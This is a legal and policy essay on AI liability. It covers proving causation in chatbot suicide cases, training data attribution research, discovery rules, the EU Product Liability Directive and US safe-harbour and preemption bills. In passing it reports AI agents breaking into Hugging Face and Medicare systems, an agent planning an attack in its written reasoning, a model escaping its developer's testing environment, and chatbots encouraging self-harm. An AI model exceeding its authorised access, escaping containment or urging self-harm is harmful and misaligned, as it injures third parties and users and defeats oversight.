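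A regulator can act on weaker evidence of causation than a court can. Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability of a causal link is very low, while a court needs a probability above 50%. An agency with the necessary powers could therefore restrict the first chatbot even though no user could win a lawsuit based on the figures.

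Reliable figures on harm from chatbots will be hard to get. Teenagers who are already in distress may talk to chatbots more, which would raise the rate of self-harm among users even if the chatbot did no harm. Average rates can also conceal harm to individuals. If a chatbot talks two people in 10,000 out of harming themselves and pushes two others into it, users and non-users will have the same rate even though two people have a genuine grievance.

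Families therefore rely mainly on evidence about the individual, especially the conversations. Moments before Sewell Setzer killed himself, the chatbot character urged him to come home to her. A defendant could point to his diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder as another cause. His mother could answer that he was diagnosed after he began using the app, so the app might have caused the illness. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own free act, which broke the chain of causation. Most now allow exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct produced an impulse the person could not resist.

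### Whether the company's fault caused the output

Chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The answer also depends on the earlier conversation, any stored information about the user, instructions from the deployer that the user cannot see, and the version of the model. If a harmful answer appears 2% of the time, an expert who enters the prompt 100 times has about a 13% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce the answer therefore proves little, and the original log is much more important as evidence.

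The claimant then has to show that the company's fault caused the harmful reply. Suppose that harmful replies appear in 3% of conversations about suicide, and that proper safety training would have cut this to 1%. The poor training accounts for two thirds of the harmful replies, which is above the 50% needed to prove this link. But if the chance that the chatbot caused the injury is 60%, the chance that the poor training caused it is only two thirds of that, or 40%. The company could argue that this is not enough, because although juries usually apply the civil standard to each element of a claim separately, both links belong to the single element of causation.

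OpenAI has supplied part of the proof in the Hugging Face incident by admitting that the monitoring system it had by August would have raised an early alert. Even if the July version would have done the same, Hugging Face would still have to show that somebody would have acted on the alert. OpenAI could dispute this by pointing out that its staff had failed to understand earlier warnings, though that argument could hurt its reputation.

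### Tracing behaviour back to training

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each document in a model's training data contributed to an output. The most direct check is to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. For large models this costs far too much, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, so most methods rely on mathematical shortcuts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, describe finding the most influential data as a fundamental open problem.

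To test the shortcuts, Yu and colleagues trained a small model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a well-known method, found about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. The second case is closer to real training data, which repeats most things many times. The researchers also found that two corrections, used together, raised the success rates of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points in their own test, so the tools may improve quickly.

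An expert witness who used training data attribution methods to trace a model's answer to particular documents would face a hard cross-examination. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families on seven models and found little agreement between the families. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and they consider its error rate and whether other specialists accept it. At present, a judge could reasonably exclude a claim that a particular document caused a particular answer.

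Even a good method may find no single cause. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples and retraining lowered the rate only to about 40%, preventing roughly a ninth of the misaligned answers. Training on just 5% of the examples produced about the same rate as training on all of them. Courts have faced this problem before in tort cases. When two fires merge and burn down a house, many American courts hold a person who set one of them liable even if the other fire alone would have destroyed it.

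The examples that mattered most also differed from model to model, so an expert who can study only an openly available model cannot safely assume that the results apply to ChatGPT. Retraining the same model is also an imperfect check. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. One retrained model therefore shows only one of the possible results of leaving certain data out.

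Some attempts have worked much better. The open model OLMo 2 learned during training to comply with dangerous requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) identified the training examples that seemed responsible. Removing the top-ranked examples cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching the labels that told the model which of two answers was better cut it by 78%. The 63% reduction means that the removed examples accounted for more than half of the harmful answers, which is the kind of proof a civil court looks for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, also reports a significant reduction from filtering and retraining.

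That result may not be typical. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied habits of an OLMo model, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, and found that for most of them, removing the suspect data often had very little effect. Outsiders could also do this work only because OLMo's developer, the research institute Ai2, keeps its training pipeline open, something the leading commercial developers don't do.

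A developer can trace some of its models' behaviour to a cause without identifying a specific training document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Investigators found that a reward used to train this personality tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problem that did not. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality.

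The goblin inquiry is a promising model for a claimant because it traced the behaviour to a reward that someone at the company chose. A family could try to show that a reward for pleasing users had made ChatGPT go along with talk of suicide, without having to find the one document behind a particular farewell. The family would need OpenAI's training records and usage data. The inquiry also shows how fast the evidence changes. By the time OpenAI published it, the company had retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It had also begun training the next model before it understood the cause.

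Courts can more easily establish whether a developer used certain data to train a model. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hiding markers in documents and checking whether a model later reveals traces of them. In one setting, the test detected 73.4% of the models that had trained on marked data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A known error rate like this makes the test suitable as evidence in court. It would help a publisher whose work a developer had copied, but it does not show that the data caused any particular answer.

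### Who holds the evidence

Users may have their own copy of a conversation, and a hacked company has its server logs. The developer holds nearly everything else: the agents' transcripts and written reasoning, the results of safety tests, staff messages, training records and the exact version of the model. In America, a claimant can usually demand relevant material through a process called discovery once the judge lets the case go ahead.

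A model's written reasoning may not be a true account of why the model acted, as Anthropic's withdrawn explanation showed. It is better evidence of what the company could have noticed, because a monitor that read an agent's plans for an attack might have raised an alert.

A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. In 2025 a court in New York went further and ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing over copyright might need them. OpenAI objected that this invaded users' privacy. The objection had some merit, since most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. The order ended that autumn.

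None of these rules makes a company create a log. The EU's AI Act does require automatic logging for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements. An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk, and six months is short when victims of a defective product have three years to sue. A better rule for agents would match the retention period to the time limit for claims. It could cover only the actions an agent takes on other people's systems, which would protect users' private conversations.

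### Two ways to ease the burden of proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets a claimant win without identifying exactly what went wrong inside a model. The AI LEAD Act, still before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, would do the same. The Directive goes further than the Act on evidence.

| Problem for the claimant | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act (introduced) |
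|---|---|---|
| The company holds the evidence | The court must order disclosure if the claim is plausible | No special rule, so ordinary discovery applies |
| The company fails to disclose it | The court presumes a defect | Ordinary court sanctions |
| The product breaks a relevant safety rule | The court presumes a defect, but the company can rebut this | The product counts as defective |
| Nobody can identify the specific defect | The court must presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | The court may infer a defect if such incidents ordinarily result from one |

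Under Article 9 of the Directive, claimants must present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, and can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. The court can also protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. The EU's top court has interpreted a similar test in competition cases, where national courts may reject broad requests as "fishing expeditions", according to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the standard for accessing evidence in competition damages cases*. Claimants who do not know what records a developer keeps may struggle to make a narrow request.

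Companies can demand evidence too, which in a case about suicide could mean the victim's medical records and years of private conversations. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which matters if a family sues the business that offered a chatbot while the developer holds the logs.

Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the article adds several presumptions that the company may rebut. In addition to the presumptions in the table, a court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, and presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. A product that lacks a logging function required by law counts as breaking a safety rule, so a developer gains nothing by leaving it out.

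The last presumption in Article 10 is the most important for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The Directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This presumption helps most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. The claim in the 33% case above would probably still fail. The Directive does not define "likely", so judges will have to decide whether the 40% chain is enough.

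Each member state still has to write these rules into its own law. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the December deadline. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so Austrian victims may have to wait to use these presumptions.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims outside the Directive's scope, such as Hugging Face, with the second link. If a victim proved certain faults and showed that the AI system's output had caused the damage, a court could have presumed, under some conditions, that the fault had caused the output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). A year later, European lawmakers were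 divided over reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The AI LEAD Act would allow a jury to infer that a product was defective, even if nobody can identify the defect, when an incident is of a kind that "ordinarily occurs" because of a defect and did not result solely from other causes. American juries can already draw this inference when, for example, a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand. Courts know from experience why bottles explode, but they have little comparable experience with chatbots that encourage self-harm. The inference would be easier to draw if an AI agent deleted a customer's files after being told only to read them.

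The bill applies this inference to the claim that a developer designed its product carelessly, and the defect must have existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. It would therefore probably not cover an escape by an internal research model. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which sides with manufacturers, criticises the bill as more aggressive than the Directive because breaking a safety rule would establish a defect rather than just raise a presumption of one. That is correct, but the claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

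### Admissions and later fixes

American courts generally allow a claimant to use a company's own public statements against it. A jury could hear that OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred". The jury would not have to treat this as an admission of negligence, since a company can regret an accident it could not reasonably have prevented. The factual details in OpenAI's August account, such as when its staff saw the first warning, would be more useful evidence than the statement of regret.

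Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using fixes a company made after the harm to prove negligence or a defect, because lawmakers did not want to punish companies for making their products safer. A judge may still admit evidence of a fix for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. A woman whose photograph Grok altered before January 2026 could not use the later block on such edits to prove a defect, but she could use it in response if xAI argued that a block was impossible.

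State rules differ. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court let claimants use later fixes to prove a defect in strict liability cases. That decision could help the families suing OpenAI in California's courts if those courts treat ChatGPT as a product. Under the European Directive, a court may consider a recall or another safety measure, but an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

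Several federal courts have held that Rule 407 does not cover a company's analysis of what went wrong, even if the analysis led to a fix. OpenAI's decision to extend its monitoring is a fix, but its finding that monitoring would have caught the attack earlier looks more like analysis. A judge might therefore exclude the decision but let the jury hear the finding.

### Whether liability makes companies less open

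Companies can respond to these rules by writing less down. The closest evidence comes from ordinary data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers and security specialists. They found that lawyers managing the response to a breach often told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing and restricted who could see the findings, to keep this material from opponents in court. Fear of lawsuits can therefore interfere with learning from an incident, though interviews cannot show how common this is.

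Experience in medicine suggests that openness about errors does not always bring more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study compared one hospital system before and after the change, and lawsuits may have been falling for other reasons. Laws that only protect doctors' apologies did not reduce malpractice claims, so an AI company that apologises without compensating anyone would probably not see the same drop in lawsuits.

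*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers giving companies immunity in return for audits and transparency, which in principle would encourage them to be fully open. Victims would lose their claims, so the paper also discusses funds that pay without proof of fault. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. It presumes causation if a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination. Nobody could yet draw up a reliable list of chatbot injuries. A fund for computer break-ins by AI agents would be more practical, because server logs can often show what an agent did.

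Aviation law separates the facts of a crash from conclusions about its cause. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's reports on the cause of an accident in a suit for damages, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. Lawmakers could adopt the same division for AI by giving victims the logs and protecting the analysis a developer does soon after an incident from use in lawsuits. The developer could then discuss its mistakes more freely, and a victim's experts could use the logs to work out the cause.

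## Limits on liability and federal override of state law

Keeping a developer's internal analysis out of court would still leave victims free to sue, but other proposals would limit the lawsuits themselves. Lawmakers have tried to do this through safe harbours and preemption. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing information or passing an audit. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, which matters a great deal because nearly all the claims that victims of AI can bring arise under state law.

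### What developers would give in return for protection

A safe harbour is easiest to judge by looking at a company that met every condition and still caused harm. In the table, the developer is assumed to have been careless but not reckless.

| Text and stage | What earns protection | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (introduced June 2025, in committee a year later) | Publishing how the model works and what instructions it follows | The professional who used the model, if also at fault, and otherwise the client |
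| California SB 813, March 2025 version (since replaced) | A certificate from a private body | The victim |
| California SB 813 as signed (September 2026, in effect from January 2027) | Nothing, though an audit counts as evidence | The developer, if the victim proves carelessness |
| Illinois SB 3444 (introduced February 2026, in committee that March) | Publishing a safety protocol and a report | The victims, if the harm is large enough |

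Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wrote the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in serving clients. Under the bill, a developer would be immune from civil liability for the AI's errors if it published two documents and clearly warned professionals about known weaknesses. The first, a model card, describes training data, tests and limitations. The second, a model specification, sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden ones and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

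The disclosure is substantial. Rating guidance, for instance, could show whether a company had rewarded its chatbot for agreeing with users. The immunity covers only professional use, so a family suing over a chatbot that a teenager used at home could cite that guidance as evidence.

Clients of professionals would bear the financial cost of the bargain. Suppose an AI tool recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and the patient's losses come to $2 million. In the first two columns, a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the doctor 30%. In the last column, only the developer is at fault.

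| | Doctor pays only a 30% share | Doctor is liable for everything | Doctor is not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Doctor pays | $600,000 | $2 million | $0 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | $1.4 million | $0 | $2 million |

Without the Act, the patient could collect the full $2 million in all three cases if both the developer and the doctor could pay. Under the Act, a doctor who had to pay the full amount probably could not recover the developer's share, because the Act would override any state claim against an immune developer over the error.

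Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity". Her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), presents licensed professionals as ultimately responsible for the advice they give. Some evidence supports placing responsibility there. In 1994 Congress ended most liability for makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. A doctor can similarly check a dose, but a pilot can inspect a plane much more thoroughly than a doctor can inspect a model. According to the Act's own findings, many AI systems are too opaque for professionals to assess easily.

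The Act also gives developers 30 days to update their documents after discovering a serious new flaw. If a developer learned on 1 March that its model confused two units of measurement, a patient harmed on 20 March could not rely on the missing update and would have to show that selling the tool with a known flaw was reckless. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and its planned effective date of 1 December 2025 has passed.

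### How California's shield disappeared

SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, at first offered developers wider protection. In the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could then have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. Only intentional misconduct was excluded, so the certificate would have protected even a reckless developer. If a certified model caused significant harm, the attorney general could have revoked the certifier's status, but that would not have revived the injured people's claims.

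The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that immunity weakens the incentive to act carefully and makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers both opposed the bill, so the shield was not simply an industry project.

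Supporters mainly argued that less litigation risk encourages investment and promotes "heightened care", and both claims appeared in draft findings before the California Legislature. The claim about investment has some support from industries where liability costs were very high. The claim about care is true only if certifiers ask for more than a court would, and a certifier competing for customers has reasons not to. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the plan as predictable and voluntary but warned lawmakers against deciding too early which rules should exist and who should certify companies.

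By May 2025 the certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This was a large retreat, because a claimant in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have added little to the burden.

The bill then stalled for the rest of the year. It returned in January 2026, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent auditors, and no company has to hire one. A developer may pay its auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under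 the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This version seems fairer to victims than the original and still useful to careful developers. A developer can show the jury a rigorous audit, and the victim can point out what the auditor missed. Technology trade associations opposed the bill even after the shield was removed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

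### Illinois and the hundredth victim

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would protect developers from liability only for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a weapon such as a biological one, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model.

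Under SB 3444, if a developer's carelessness let an agent shut down hospital equipment, killing 99 patients and seriously hurting nobody else, their families could sue under ordinary law. If 100 died, none of the families could recover anything. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill has similar thresholds but makes developers strictly liable above them. Supporters of SB 3444 could argue that no company can pay for such a disaster, but that is a reason to cap damages or require insurance, as Congress did for nuclear power, rather than to leave victims with nothing.

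Illinois would also get little new safety work in return. A developer with a suitable protocol would count as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed. The bill is also loosely drafted, because it deems such a developer to have complied with the whole subsection, which also contains the exclusion for reckless conduct. A court would probably not read this as protecting reckless developers, but a lawyer could argue that it does.

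Tolomia (2026), citing Wired, reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows the bill in a Senate committee in late March, with a deadline of 24 April. Illinois did enact a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, according to the Daily Herald. From 2028, it will require the largest developers to have annual outside audits. Victims can't sue under SB 315, but the Legal Examiner notes that they can still bring negligence and product-liability claims.

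### A minimum, a ceiling or a freeze

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but Congress can choose how much state law to override. For example, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If Congress set a 15-day limit as a minimum standard, or "floor", New York could keep its stricter deadline. If the limit were a "ceiling", developers would have 15 days everywhere. A freeze would stop states from enforcing their rules for a fixed period, whether or not Congress had replaced them.

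| Proposal and stage | Effect on state law | Ordinary injury lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (introduced, September 2025) | Minimum | Survive, alongside a new federal claim |
| White House framework (recommendations, March 2026) | Ceiling on state rules for AI development | Mostly survive, but suits over other people's misuse are at risk |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Three-year freeze on rules for model development | Survive |
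| FRONTIER Act (introduced, July 2026) | Ceiling on three kinds of safety rule | Survive |
| Senate negotiators' bill (unpublished draft, September 2026) | Overrides state AI laws | Unclear |

The RISE Act would limit injury lawsuits more directly than most of these proposals, because it would expressly override state claims against developers that qualify for immunity. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still pass stronger protections.

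In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 telling his science office to recommend federal legislation that would override conflicting state laws. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. Under them, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of a model, but could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. If Congress treated damages as a penalty, the rule on third parties could matter most to people like the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

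### The three-year freeze and its successor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would bar states for three years from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing a law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, so existing laws would stop operating too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those affected. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

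General laws and laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. If a chatbot law requires a company to change how it trains a model, a developer could argue that the law regulates development.

The same problem affects several liability measures:

- Ordinary negligence and product-liability law would survive, because it applies to everyone.
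- California's AB 316, which bars the autonomy defence, would probably survive, since it limits what a defendant may argue in court and does not tell anyone how to build a model.
- New Jersey's A5607 would be open to challenge if a claimant used it to attack a chatbot's training.
- The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, if a state passed it, would be in serious trouble, because it declares the development of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous.

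Supreme Court decisions give victims some reassurance. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a boat engine after its propeller struck and killed his wife. The federal boating statute barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Court held that this phrase did not cover ordinary injury claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), however, the Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose between safety devices, even though Congress had preserved ordinary lawsuits. An AI developer that had passed a federal audit could make a similar argument. Congress could prevent this by stating that passing an audit is no defence to an injury claim.

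Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from their draft, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a bar on new state obligations covering outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It mentions no expiry date, so the bar could last much longer than the draft's. The bill would preserve general laws, rules for deployers and users, and laws protecting minors.

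In return for overriding some state law, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Reportable incidents would include "loss of control", and the bill's summary does not require that anyone was hurt, so the bill would fit the Hugging Face break-in better than California's SB 53 does. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, linked the bill to a model that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft but welcomed the narrower preemption.

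Neither House bill would compensate victims. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft in October, is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. Passing it together with the FRONTIER Act would therefore give developers uniform safety rules without reducing the pressure from lawsuits.

In the Senate, the negotiators' draft would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws, Stan reported in September. A few days earlier, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described senators as divided over how far to go, though their bill was still the most likely to move that year. None of these measures had become law by early December 2026. The wording on private claims could matter more to victims than anything else in the Senate bill. If only a federal agency could enforce the new duty and the bill also displaced state negligence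 law, developers would have a clearer duty, but victims could not sue them for breaching it.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue first that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road", and Senator Blackburn wants a single national rulebook. The evidence for this argument is weak in the case of the laws these bills mainly target. California, New York and Illinois define the most powerful models in nearly the same way and require similar safety plans. Their reporting deadlines differ but do not conflict, since a company meets all three if it reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

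The argument for federal override is stronger for chatbots. California requires reminders and New Jersey is considering liability for any injury to a user, so a small company might have to build several versions of one product. This is a reason for uniform product rules, but companies already operate under injury laws that differ by state. Car makers, for example, sell the same models in states that divide damages differently.

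Republicans such as Trump and Senator Ernst also warn that regulation could let China win the AI race. They have offered no evidence that state lawsuits have delayed an American model. China has itself required many public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register with the government since 2023. Research on other industries suggests that very high liability costs can reduce innovation, so the warning is a stronger argument against unlimited strict liability than against a duty of reasonable care.

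The White House objects to blaming developers for other people's crimes, and it is right that a developer cannot watch everything its customers do. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2005, when it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their weapons, with exceptions such as for makers that knowingly broke sales laws. But state courts already hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime, and a total ban on such suits would also protect a developer that ignored obvious misuse. The objection does not apply to the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, because no outsider had misused the agents.

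### What victims could lose

Opponents of preemption fear that it would take away the only remedies people now have. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the Great American AI Act's freeze a "generational mistake" and described state lawmakers as a backstop while Congress stalls, Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Both groups campaign for AI regulation, but the record supports their concern. Congress has passed none of the federal liability bills discussed here, while claims under state law have already led to settlements with families.

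How much victims would lose depends on which state laws Congress overrides. Only the attorney general can sue under the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Overriding those laws would not take away any victim's right to sue, although it could deprive victims of published reports that would help them prove a claim. Overriding California's SB 243 would remove a right to at least $1,000 per violation. Overriding ordinary negligence and product-liability law would be far worse for victims, because Congress has enacted no general substitute. The federal hacking statute allows private suits, but Hugging Face would have to prove an intention that OpenAI apparently never had.

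Without lawsuits there would also be no discovery, and the public might never learn what a developer knew.

### Industry's part in the drafting

Companies also influence liability by helping to write the definitions in state bills. An NPR investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), found that technology companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their main products. It features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

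A law's definitions can decide a case before safety is considered. If a law covers only chatbots marketed as companions, it would not apply when a lonely teenager confides in a general-purpose assistant, even if the conversation were identical. Google could reasonably respond that legislators need technical advice and that a rule written for companions makes little sense for a chatbot that tracks parcels. That argument justifies exempting narrow tools, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant that will discuss any subject. Google sells such an assistant, so it has a commercial interest in how the law defines the products it covers.

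At the September hearing, Senator Hawley accused AI companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law while refusing responsibility for harm. An exemption could have a legitimate purpose, because competitors that agree to slow down or share safety findings risk an antitrust suit like the one filed in September. An antitrust exemption would not protect anyone from an injury claim. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the Great American AI Act would extend that law through fiscal year 2035. A similarly narrow exemption for reports of dangerous model behaviour would be easier to defend than permission to agree on when to release products.

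The industry is divided on regulation. Business groups opposed the House draft, as did labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the power to block unsafe models, which goes well beyond the RISE Act's requirement to publish documents. He also compared AI with aircraft. American airlines and aircraft makers must satisfy federal safety inspectors and can still be sued after a crash, so a company that accepts the comparison has little reason to ask for immunity.
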